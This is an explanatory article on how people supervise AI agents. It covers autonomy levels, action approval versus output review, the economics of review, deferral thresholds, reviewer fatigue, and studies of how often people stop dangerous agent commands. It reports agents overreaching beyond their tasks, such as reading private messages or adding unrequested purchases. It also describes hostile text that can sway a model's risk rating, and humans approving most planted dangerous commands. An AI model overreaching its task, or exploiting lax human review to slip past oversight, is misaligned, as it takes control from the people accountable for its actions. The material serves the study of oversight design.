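# Human-in-the-loop modes for AI agents: autonomy, collaboration and the review of outputs

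## What an agent is, and the modes in which people work with one

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. It can run code, search a database, send a message or publish a post, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and produce text for the public. In each case, somebody has to decide how much of the work the agent does alone and whether a person sees the result before it takes effect. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for several arrangements that keep a person involved, and these differ a good deal in speed, labour and risk.

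There is no agreed definition of "agent". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the word for a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within an environment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) emphasizes what surrounds the model, namely a set of permissions and a loop in which the model picks a step, the software carries it out and the result feeds into the next choice. On that view, the same model can be part of two quite different agents, one that may only draft a reply and one that may post it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed products, sets thresholds instead of choosing a definition, such as write access to a computer and at least three reliable uses of a tool without step-by-step instructions. The broad sense is enough for questions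 about review, which depend on whether an output can take effect without a person.

Autonomy is how far an agent works without human direction or approval. A public-facing system is one whose outputs reach people outside the organisation that runs it. The example for all the modes below is an invented online shop that sells kitchen appliances. Customers ask about parcels, returns and repairs on the shop's public social network account. The shop's agent can look up orders, read the returns policy and post replies under the shop's name.

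### The modes, from help on request to no check at all

A mode is a fixed division of work and decisions between a person and an agent. Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the consultant level, for example, the user gives advice when the agent requests it.

An *operator* does the work with the agent's help. The shop's employee opens each question, decides what to say, and may ask the agent to find the order or shorten a paragraph. The employee does the planning, and the agent acts only when the employee calls on it or approves its suggestion. Because employees write the answers, the shop can reply only as fast as they can write.

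A *collaborator* shares the work throughout. The agent drafts answers about late parcels while the employee deals with an angry customer, and either can hand a thread to the other. The employee can rewrite any draft and take over at any point, so the two need a shared view of who has done what.

When the person acts as a *consultant*, the agent plans and does most of the work but asks them for knowledge or preferences. For example, if a customer's warranty ran out two days ago, the agent asks an employee whether the shop will make an exception, then writes and posts the reply. The employee can ask for changes but may have no way to edit the text or take over directly. The weak point is the timing of the agent's questions, because an agent that misreads the returns policy without any sign of doubt will not ask about it.

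An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password, or has reached an action that needs permission. The person can decide in advance which actions need permission. The shop might require approval for any reply that promises money. This is a form of selective review, in which a person checks only the outputs that a rule or a model flags as risky or uncertain. Or the shop might treat every public reply as consequential and require an employee to approve each one before it is posted.

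An *observer* can read the activity log and use an emergency off switch, but has no other control. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 products they studied, although all four can run autonomously.

Supervisors can often intervene more selectively than this last level allows. An employee who watches the shop's replies as they appear can delete one without shutting the agent down, and an employee who checks a sample the next morning can post corrections. The five levels also do not distinguish the mode in which a log exists but nobody reads it.

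An invented example shows the differences. Suppose the account gets 300 questions a day, and an employee needs four minutes to write a reply or half a minute to check a draft. Two in every 100 of the agent's drafts, or six a day, are unfit to publish. Suppose also that a person who checks a bad draft recognises it two times in three, a share called the *catch rate*. Stopping an acceptable reply by mistake is a *false block*. For selective review, assume that the flags pick out 60 drafts, including four of the six bad ones.

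| Mode | Wait before a reply appears | Staff time per day | Bad replies that appear per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee writes, agent helps | Until an employee writes it | Up to 20 hours | The employee's own errors, plus any bad suggestions the employee accepts |
| Both work throughout | Shorter, but tied to working hours | Less than 20 hours, depending on the split | Errors on both sides that neither corrects |
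| Agent works and consults | Seconds, unless it asks | A few minutes per question asked | Up to 6 |
| Employee approves every reply | Until a reviewer reaches it | 2.5 hours | 2 |
| Employee approves flagged replies | Seconds for most | 30 minutes | Between 3 and 4 |
| Employee watches live | Seconds | 2.5 hours of reading, spread over the day | 6, of which 4 soon come down |
| Employee audits one reply in ten | Seconds | 15 minutes | 6, with fewer than one in the average sample |
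| Nobody checks | Seconds | None | 6 |

Approving every reply before it goes out takes the shop the same reading time as watching every reply, and catches the same four mistakes. Approval keeps those mistakes from reaching customers, but it delays replies, so a question that arrives at midnight waits until morning. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad reply would do.

The five levels fit this example less neatly than they fit office work. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and on the shop's account that is the customer, who controls nothing. Zhu and Cai's division suits public-facing systems better. It separates the party that delegates authority to the agent, the human operator who approves, monitors or takes over on that party's behalf, and the people whom the results affect, who may be neither. In software work the first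 two are often the same person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concentrates on this case, in which an agent asks its own user for approval. A programmer who approves a command knows the task and will live with the result, whereas the shop's reviewer reads other people's conversations in bulk, so applying findings about the programmer to the reviewer requires some care.

### Why autonomy is a choice

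Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability because they want developers to treat autonomy as a decision. A developer can build an agent at any of the five levels of autonomy with the same model, tools and environment. The essay illustrates all five with one agent and one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A developer could also require a strong agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow, simple task. If autonomy rose automatically with capability, people would supervise each better model less without anyone having chosen that.

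*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting in the software around the model, which an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. Businesses can build agents with HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined. These agents require approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically in response to an event can run in the background without approval. The shop could likewise let its agent answer parcel questions unattended and hold every reply about refunds for approval.

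The separation becomes less clear when Feng and colleagues turn to measurement. They propose running an agent unaided on a set of tasks, gradually adding human help until it passes some threshold of success, and assigning its level based on how much help it needed. This procedure measures how much supervision the agent needs to succeed, which depends largely on its capability, rather than how much its operator actually provides. Accidents become likely when the operator provides less supervision than the agent needs.

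The idea of graded control is older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a human operator and a computer should divide the work of controlling undersea vehicles remotely. Their ten levels of automation became a standard reference. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. An agent that finds the order and drafts the reply, while an employee decides whether to post it, has high automation in the early functions and low automation at the end. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, the shop's employee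 now reads replies instead of writing them, which takes different skills.

### What a person checks, and when

Papers define the "loop" terms differently, so it is clearer to name the check a person performs. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction in which a process with a person *in* the loop produces no output without them, whereas a person *on* the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) distinguish the terms by how often the person takes part. They use "in the loop" for taking part in most or all decisions and "on the loop" for taking over when something fails. An employee who approves only the refund replies is in the loop for those replies under the first definition but hardly in it under the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)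 adds a person *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate.

*Action approval* means that a person allows or refuses a single step while the agent works, such as opening a customer's order record. *Output review* means that a person reads what the agent produced and releases, edits or blocks it before it takes effect. The two can look identical on a screen when the agent asks to post a reply, because posting is a step and the reply is an output. An employee who clicks "allow" without reading the reply has approved the action but has not reviewed the output.

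Under *monitoring*, the agent acts without waiting while a person watches and can interrupt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent with a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. In an *after-the-fact audit*, a person checks all or a sample of the outputs after their release. The phrase "review after execution" can refer to either an audit or output review. *Externalization in LLM Agents* uses "post-execution review" for a pattern in which the agent acts and then shows its results before committing them or continuing. Checking a reply is output review if it is still a draft on the shop's own server, and an audit if it is already public.

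A model or classifier can also replace the person at any of these points, as an *automated reviewer* that allows or blocks the agent's actions. This removes most of the delay, but the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent if the two are based on similar models.

Reviewers also differ in what they may do with a draft. Suppose a reply explains the returns procedure well but gives 60 days where the policy allows 30. A reviewer who can edit can correct the number and post the reply, while one who can only release or block it must either publish the error or leave the customer waiting for another draft. Commercial tools offer both arrangements. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the software framework LangChain lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents distinguishes a simple confirmation from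 a handover in which the person changes the details. Editing preserves useful work, but it takes longer and can introduce new errors.

None of these powers guarantees that the person pays attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and *approval fatigue* is the decline in attention as requests accumulate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy load. The figure of two bad replies a day in the row for full approval therefore depends on how closely the reviewer checks, and a tired reviewer could let through nearly all six.

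### What is different about public output

An organisation often has time to repair a mistake that stays inside it. A programmer can compare an agent's changes with the previous version, run tests and restore the old code. If a public reply contains a customer's home address, the shop can delete it, but other people may already have copied it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports growing interest in "undo" functions that reverse an agent's actions as a unit, but these are far better suited to changes in a database than to posts that people have already read. Checking replies after publication can therefore limit the harm from a bad one but cannot stop it from appearing.

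Readers also attribute the reply to the shop, because it carries the shop's name and need not reveal that a machine wrote it. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI involvement by default for 21 of the 30 products they studied, and platforms for businesses generally leave the duty to disclose to the company that deploys the agent. Customers therefore take a refund promise sent from the shop's account as the shop's own, whichever mode produced it.

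Some of the harm falls on strangers. If the agent tells a customer that a recalled kettle is safe to use, anyone with the same kettle may read the answer and rely on it. Those readers did not choose the agent, cannot see how the shop supervises it, and have no say in whether a faster answer is worth a higher chance of a wrong one. Zhu and Cai argue that this is why affected people need separate channels for notice, contestation and remedy. A programmer who skips a check mostly risks their own work, but a shop that skips one keeps the savings in labour while its customers and other readers carry part of the risk.

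## The costs and benefits of reviewing each output

The shop pays an employee to read each reply before it goes out, but it benefits only when the reply contains an error and the employee notices it. A short calculation shows how common, costly and noticeable errors must be for the review to save more than it costs.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are bad, *L* the loss from releasing a bad one and *V* the value of releasing a good one. The reviewer blocks a share *d* of bad outputs (the catch rate) and a share *f* of good ones (the false-block rate). Each review costs *c*.

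Compare reviewing an output with releasing it unread. With probability *p·d* the output is bad and the reviewer stops it, which saves *L*. With probability (1 − *p*)·*f* it is good and the reviewer stops it anyway, which forfeits *V*. The reading costs *c* either way. Review therefore pays when

*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·V*

and the left side minus the right side is the net gain per output.

Suppose *p* = 2%, *L* = 500, *V* = 5, *f* = 1% and *c* = 1. These values are illustrative and not taken from a real business. Setting *c* to 1 makes the cost of one review the unit, so a bad reply does damage equal to the cost of 500 reviews. At half a minute per review, that is a little over four hours of staff time.

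A reviewer who catches 60% of bad replies saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = 6 units per output. Reading costs 1 unit and wrongly blocked replies cost about 0.05, so the net gain is about 4.95. At a catch rate of 14%, the net gain falls to about 0.35, and at 5%, review loses about 0.55 per output. Review breaks even at a catch rate of about 10.5%. False blocks barely affect the result because a good reply is worth so little, but they would matter more to a news site whose articles are valuable and urgent.

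Review can improve the result without making publishing worthwhile. Without review, the average reply brings 4.9 units of value and 10 units of expected damage, for a net loss of 5.1. Review at a 60% catch rate reduces the loss to about 0.15, which is still slightly worse than posting nothing. Even if the agent cost nothing to run, the shop would need a catch rate above about 61.5% to benefit from publishing.

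Reviewing longer documents takes much more than half a minute. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 produced the draft in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most 3.6 times faster, even if all the drafts are perfect.

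The catch rate also rises with the time spent on a review. Lijo models this with a formula from search theory. If an error takes *κ* minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/*κ*), so each extra minute adds less than the one before. It is sensible to stop when the chance that the draft still contains an error falls to *κ* divided by the difference between the minutes lost to a released error and the minutes needed for a repair. If *κ* is 5 minutes, a released error loses 600 minutes and a repair takes 10, that chance is about 0.85%.

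It follows that a better agent saves time without reducing the number of errors released, at least for a while. If 10% of drafts are bad, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each, and if 2% are bad, about 4 minutes. In both cases roughly 0.85% of the released drafts contain an error. Quality improves only when the agent's own error rate drops below 0.85%, and at that point checking no longer pays. Making errors easier to find helps sooner. If the shop displays the relevant paragraph of the returns policy beside each draft and halves *κ*, the share of bad replies that get through also roughly halves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports experiments in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort, which suggests a second benefit from the same change.<br>

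Agents also produce drafts faster than organisations can add reviewers, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so dropping review becomes more tempting as *p* falls. With a catch rate of 60%, review in the shop's example is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.35% of outputs are bad. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that software has already passed this kind of threshold. In its account, automated reviewers leave few defects for a person to find, while developers at large organisations still spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. The threshold depends heavily on *L*, however. A programmer can often reverse a faulty change, which limits *L*. If a public error costs the shop 5,000 units instead of 500, review remains worthwhile until *p* falls below about 0.035%.

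An organisation also needs evidence that its agent has become that reliable. Lijo applies the statistical rule that if *k* checked drafts contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*k* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.35% therefore takes about 860 error-free drafts in a row, or about three days of the shop's replies. Showing that it is below 0.035% takes almost a month. The checkers must find every error, so the audit has to be far more thorough than an ordinary review.

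### Reviewing only the risky outputs

Suppose the shop uses a score to select 10% of outputs for a person to read, and these contain 80% of the bad ones. If the reviewer catches 60% of the bad outputs they read, the shop saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 500 = 4.8 units per output and spends 0.1 on reading. After a tiny loss from false blocks, the gain is about 4.70, which is 95% of the 4.95 gained by reading everything, for a tenth of the labour.

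| Catch rate | Gain per output, all reviewed | Gain per output, riskiest 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.95 | 4.70 |
| 14% | 0.35 | 1.02 |
| 5% | −0.55 | 0.30 |

Selective review does better than full review when the reviewer is weak, because it wastes less reading on good replies. These gains depend on how well the score identifies bad replies. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that a small model's error rate on 1,218 test prompts fell from 7.3% to 2.6% when the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence were set aside, so that fifth contained about 72% of the errors. With a score of that quality, the shop would gain about 4.1 units for a fifth of the labour.

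The shop needs a *threshold*, the score at which a draft goes to a person. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines two measures of the result. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model handles alone, and *risk* is the error rate among those cases. A stricter threshold usually lowers both.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the optimal rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a case. If declining has a fixed cost, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is high enough to justify the risk. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. A model should hand a case to a person when its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. With the shop's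 costs of 1 for labour and 500 for an error, the threshold is 99.8%.

That formula assumes the person always gets the case right. In the shop's model, the threshold is about 99.65% for a reviewer who catches 60% of bad replies and about 95.8% for one who catches 5%. A weaker reviewer should therefore see fewer drafts, and only the riskier ones.

A score is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that 99 in 100 of the drafts scored at 99% are acceptable. A shop needs accurate probabilities if it uses a cost threshold to decide which drafts to review, but only a correct ranking if it always reviews the riskiest tenth. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* explains that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors. Developers can often correct the probabilities without retraining the model. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related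 Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), rescaling a model's confidence reduced a standard measure of calibration error from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing any predicted label.

Language models often misjudge how accurate their own decisions are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks that included judging whether Wikipedia comments were toxic, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan-approval condition and 27 points too high in one condition with Wikipedia comments.

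A single threshold can also protect some readers better than others. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) found that a threshold set on pooled data was stricter than necessary for well-resourced languages and too lax for difficult ones. Separate thresholds met the reliability target in every language, but some languages then needed far more human review. A shop that answers in several languages would need more reviewers for those languages.

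### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every case handed to a reviewer, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this constant with the person's expected loss on each case, an approach they called *learning to defer*. In their example, a model is uncertain about a rare form of melanoma but should still make the prediction if the doctor is even worse at recognising it. Likewise, the shop gains little by sending an uncertain reply in German to an employee who cannot read German.

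Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally serious, the optimal rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also showed why it can be a mistake to train the model first and add the deferral rule afterwards. A model of limited capacity may then use that capacity on cases the expert would handle anyway, whereas joint training lets it specialise in the rest. Joint training requires records of reviewers' decisions, and these records become outdated when the staff change.

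More recent work addresses how to choose cases for review when the number of reviews is fixed. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) ranks cases by how much a person's input should improve the final decision. Ranking by uncertainty alone can send a reviewer many cases in which either answer would lead to the same action.

Confidence scores can't flag errors that the model is confident about. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, and GPT-5.2 reported the highest level of confidence in 80% of its wrong predictions. Predicting refusals is very different from answering customers, but a model could be just as confident in a wrong reply about a returns policy.

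Such errors can also stay hidden. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns how reliable a model is from the cases that experts review. If early results make a confidence level look safer than it is, the system stops sending cases at that level to experts and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of reliability until it has enough reviews. The shop could also review a random sample of unflagged replies, but in the example above only about one in 225 would be bad, so evidence would build up slowly.

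Another safeguard is to use deterministic rules to decide which actions need approval. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends this because hostile text in a request could cause a language model to rate the request as low-risk. The guidance lists external communications among the higher-risk operations, along with financial transactions and data deletion. Read literally, it would require approval for all of the shop's public replies, but it also warns that sending every action for review leads reviewers to approve them without proper checks. The shop could resolve the conflict with narrower rules, such as requiring review of any reply that mentions refunds or product safety.

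### Waiting for a reviewer

The calculation so far ignores delay. If one reviewer can handle 60 items an hour on average, and items arrive at random and vary in how long they take, the standard queueing model gives a mean time from arrival to decision of 1/(60 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the number of arrivals per hour. That is 10 minutes at 54 arrivals an hour and a full hour at 59. At 60 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

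Five extra items an hour thus make the wait six times as long. Each item delays those behind it, and near full capacity this delay makes up most of the waiting that the item adds. At 54 arrivals an hour, one more item adds about 100 minutes of waiting in total, and at 59 it adds about 60 hours. Even if an hour's wait costs only a tenth of a unit, those 60 hours cost 6 units, more than the 4.95 the shop gains by reviewing an average output.

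The threshold for review should therefore change with the backlog. Saketos and colleagues proved that the best policy in their model is to compare the expected loss from an error with the total loss from deferring to an expert, including the delay that one more item will cause later. When the queue is long, only riskier cases should be sent for review. In their simulations with medical exam questions, accounting for the queue brought no benefit when experts could keep up, but became essential once they fell behind. The model assumes that experts are always right and a backlog does not make them careless.

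A reviewer under pressure may read faster. If a minute's reading catches 60% of bad replies, Lijo's formula implies that half a minute catches only about 37%. The queue would seem under control while more errors got through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that more accurate models may not relieve the pressure, because organisations may respond by producing more. It proposes estimating the mental effort each submission requires and capping the total admitted to review in each period. With a cap, some of the shop's replies would wait until the next day or never appear.

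### Why rare errors are easy to miss

In the model, the catch rate does not depend on the error rate, but people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about industrial process control. Designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skill without practice, so they may be least prepared when a difficult failure occurs. Similarly, an employee who no longer writes replies could forget the details of the returns policy needed for a good check.

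Experiments on visual search have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original result, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, so that about 1% of cases were positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. The second reading took place in a laboratory, so rarity was not the only difference, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the hospital, where they believed they were screening real patients.

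Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 29 publications on the effect. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed the effect as much as novices did. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that publication bias inflates the average. Immediate feedback after each case made people even more inclined to answer "absent", apparently because it kept reminding them how rare targets were.

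A drop in the catch rate from 88% to 70%, as in the mammography study, would reduce the shop's gain from review by 1.8 units per output, but review would still be well worth doing. The drop could be larger or smaller for text than for images. A false sentence may look exactly like a true one, so the reviewer finds the error only by checking a source. The effect of rarity also strengthens the case for selective review, because 16% of the flagged drafts in the example are bad, compared with 2% of all drafts. If this higher share raised the catch rate from 60% to 64%, selective review would produce a larger gain than full review.

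Reviewers might also catch more errors if the shop planted known ones among the drafts. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train and monitor screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets helped people find rare real ones, but mainly when the two looked alike. Planted spelling mistakes would therefore do little to help reviewers detect false safety advice. Researchers also dispute why people miss rare targets, and the best remedy may depend on the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. If so, shorter shifts might work better than planted errors.

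A reviewer who expects few errors may also check less. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When it gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only because it checked less. The experiment tested one AI model and no people, but both have an incentive to check less after a long run of good drafts.

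### Shared blind spots and very large losses

Multiplying an average catch rate by an average loss gives a reliable result only if the two are unrelated. Suppose nine in ten bad replies are clumsy mistakes that each cause a loss of 50 units, and reviewers catch 65% of them. The tenth is a plausible but false statement about safety that causes a loss of 4,550, and reviewers catch 15% of those. The average loss is still 500 and the average catch rate still 60%, but the gain from full review falls from 4.95 to about 0.90.

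Reviewers may well be worst at catching plausible errors, because the draft itself influences their judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions reduced very experienced radiologists' correct readings from 82% to 46%. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that incorrect advice also swayed people judging defendants in a simulation. A reviewer who consults the same outdated policy page as the agent will also repeat the agent's mistake, however attentively they read.

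The average loss is hard to measure if a few errors account for most of it. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 bad replies cost 100 units each and the other costs 400,000. The average is again about 500. With six bad replies a day and no review, the shop has a 58% chance of going three months without an expensive one. It would then estimate *L* at 100 from its records and the gain from review at only about 0.15 per output, so a manager might decide against review.

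The shop may also count only the losses it bears itself. If 400 of the 500 units fall on customers and other readers, its own *L* is 100. With a catch rate of 14%, review then leaves the shop about 0.77 worse off per output, although it brings a net gain of 0.35 when everyone's losses are counted. The shop would have a financial reason to drop a check that benefits the public as a whole.

### What editing adds

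The model leaves out the value of edits. In the shop's example, turning bad drafts into good replies adds at most 0.06 units per output, because few drafts are bad and a good reply is worth only 5. Improving acceptable drafts could add far more. If edits make each good reply a fifth more useful, they add about 0.98 units per output, which nearly covers the cost of the review. Full review would then be worthwhile even at a catch rate of 5%, unless editing doubled the time per draft. This benefit also favours full review over selective review, which leaves most replies unimproved.

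People may add more as editors than as approvers. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI were more likely to lose performance on decisions than on creative tasks. Approving a reply is a decision, while rewriting one is closer to creative work. However, the analysis does not compare approving and editing within a single review process, and an editor still has to decide whether the facts are right.

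Editing also changes which drafts a reviewer should check first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to rank 720 answers, half of them wrong, for a reviewer who could check only 20%. One used only the estimated risk of error. The other also considered how easily someone could correct the answer and how serious the error was. Both selected about 40% of the wrong answers, but the second selected about 102 that could be repaired with the available evidence, compared with 43 for the first. The researchers planted the errors and used fixed rules in place of human editors.

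The second ranking had a drawback for public text. It left more harm unreviewed when Park and colleagues weighted the errors by severity, and it sent the reviewer none of the answers that overstated a finding's scope. Their main measure gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer that nobody could repair. But if a shop's draft wrongly tells customers that a recalled kettle is safe, blocking it prevents the harm even when the reviewer has no time to write a better answer.

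## Experiments on how much reviewers catch

The cost calculation depends heavily on the catch rate, which the shop's example assumed. Several experiments in 2026 measured it by giving people bad actions or wrong answers to check and counting how many they stopped. Average catch rates ranged from about one in seven to three in four, so it matters which experiment most resembles the shop.

### One dangerous command per session

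The largest experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared two modes of the company's coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the programmer before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, an automated reviewer makes most of these decisions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

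The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they blocked.

Adding a human check after auto mode would have helped little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%. That is well below their average of 13.6%, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people too. Together the two would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

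The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The shop's break-even catch rate is about 10.5%, so at these rates a review would pay for itself at the start of a shift and lose money later.

Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic did not report how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers who saw the command early still approved it about 83% of the time. Rest breaks or shorter shifts would not have prevented most of them.

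The headline comparison warrants caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and used the result to justify a change to its own product. Its article gives no false-block rate for this experiment, although a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and programmers might check more carefully when their own files are at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful.

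The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the main conclusion that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour and that auto mode is the better choice. But 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection from hostile instructions. Willison preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which limits the damage no matter who does the reviewing.

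The experiment is harder to apply to public text, and the 13.6% catch rate could be too high or too low for the shop. A programmer can often recognise a dangerous command from its wording, but a wrong returns period gives no such clue, which suggests that the shop's reviewer would catch even less. However, the shop pays its reviewer to read replies, while a programmer has other work and may treat each prompt as an interruption.

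### Why smaller experiments found higher rates

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who work outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action and stopped 59.6% of the overreach.

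Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests were malicious. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next step, stopped 45% of the malicious requests.

Both experiments concern action approval. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing output review. In the last of its three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company judged finished answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers when they used the agent's standard display.

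| Experiment | Share of items that were bad | Average time per item | Bad items stopped | Good items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, manual approval | One command per session | Not reported | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 8 seconds | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 16 seconds (median) | 45% | 8.3% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, standard display | 50% | 3.9 minutes | 54% | 8.3% |

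In the three smaller experiments, bad items were common enough for participants to expect them. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a session of 50 prompts, or 2%, the same share as the shop's reviewer. The gap in results between the experiments fits the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Hossain and colleagues also warn that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare. But the participants and tasks differed too, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

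Reviewers who spent more time per item did not catch a larger share of errors. Participants in Yan's study took about eight seconds to decide on an action, and those who judged finished answers took nearly four minutes, but the shares they caught were similar. A reviewer can see an unrequested purchase in the prompt itself, but has to look up the right price to spot a wrong one in a finished answer. Most of the shop's errors require this kind of lookup, and its reviewer has half a minute.

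In Yan's experiment, the agent tried to post publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action stopped the post in 27 of 34 cases, more often than any other overreach, but stopped an unrequested phone call to the airport in only four. People may be more alert when an agent is about to publish something. For the shop's reviewer, publication doesn't make an item stand out, because everything in the queue is to be published. Some participants may also have approved an overreach because they wanted it, rather than through inattention. For example, they might have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the agent added, even though the task did not mention it.

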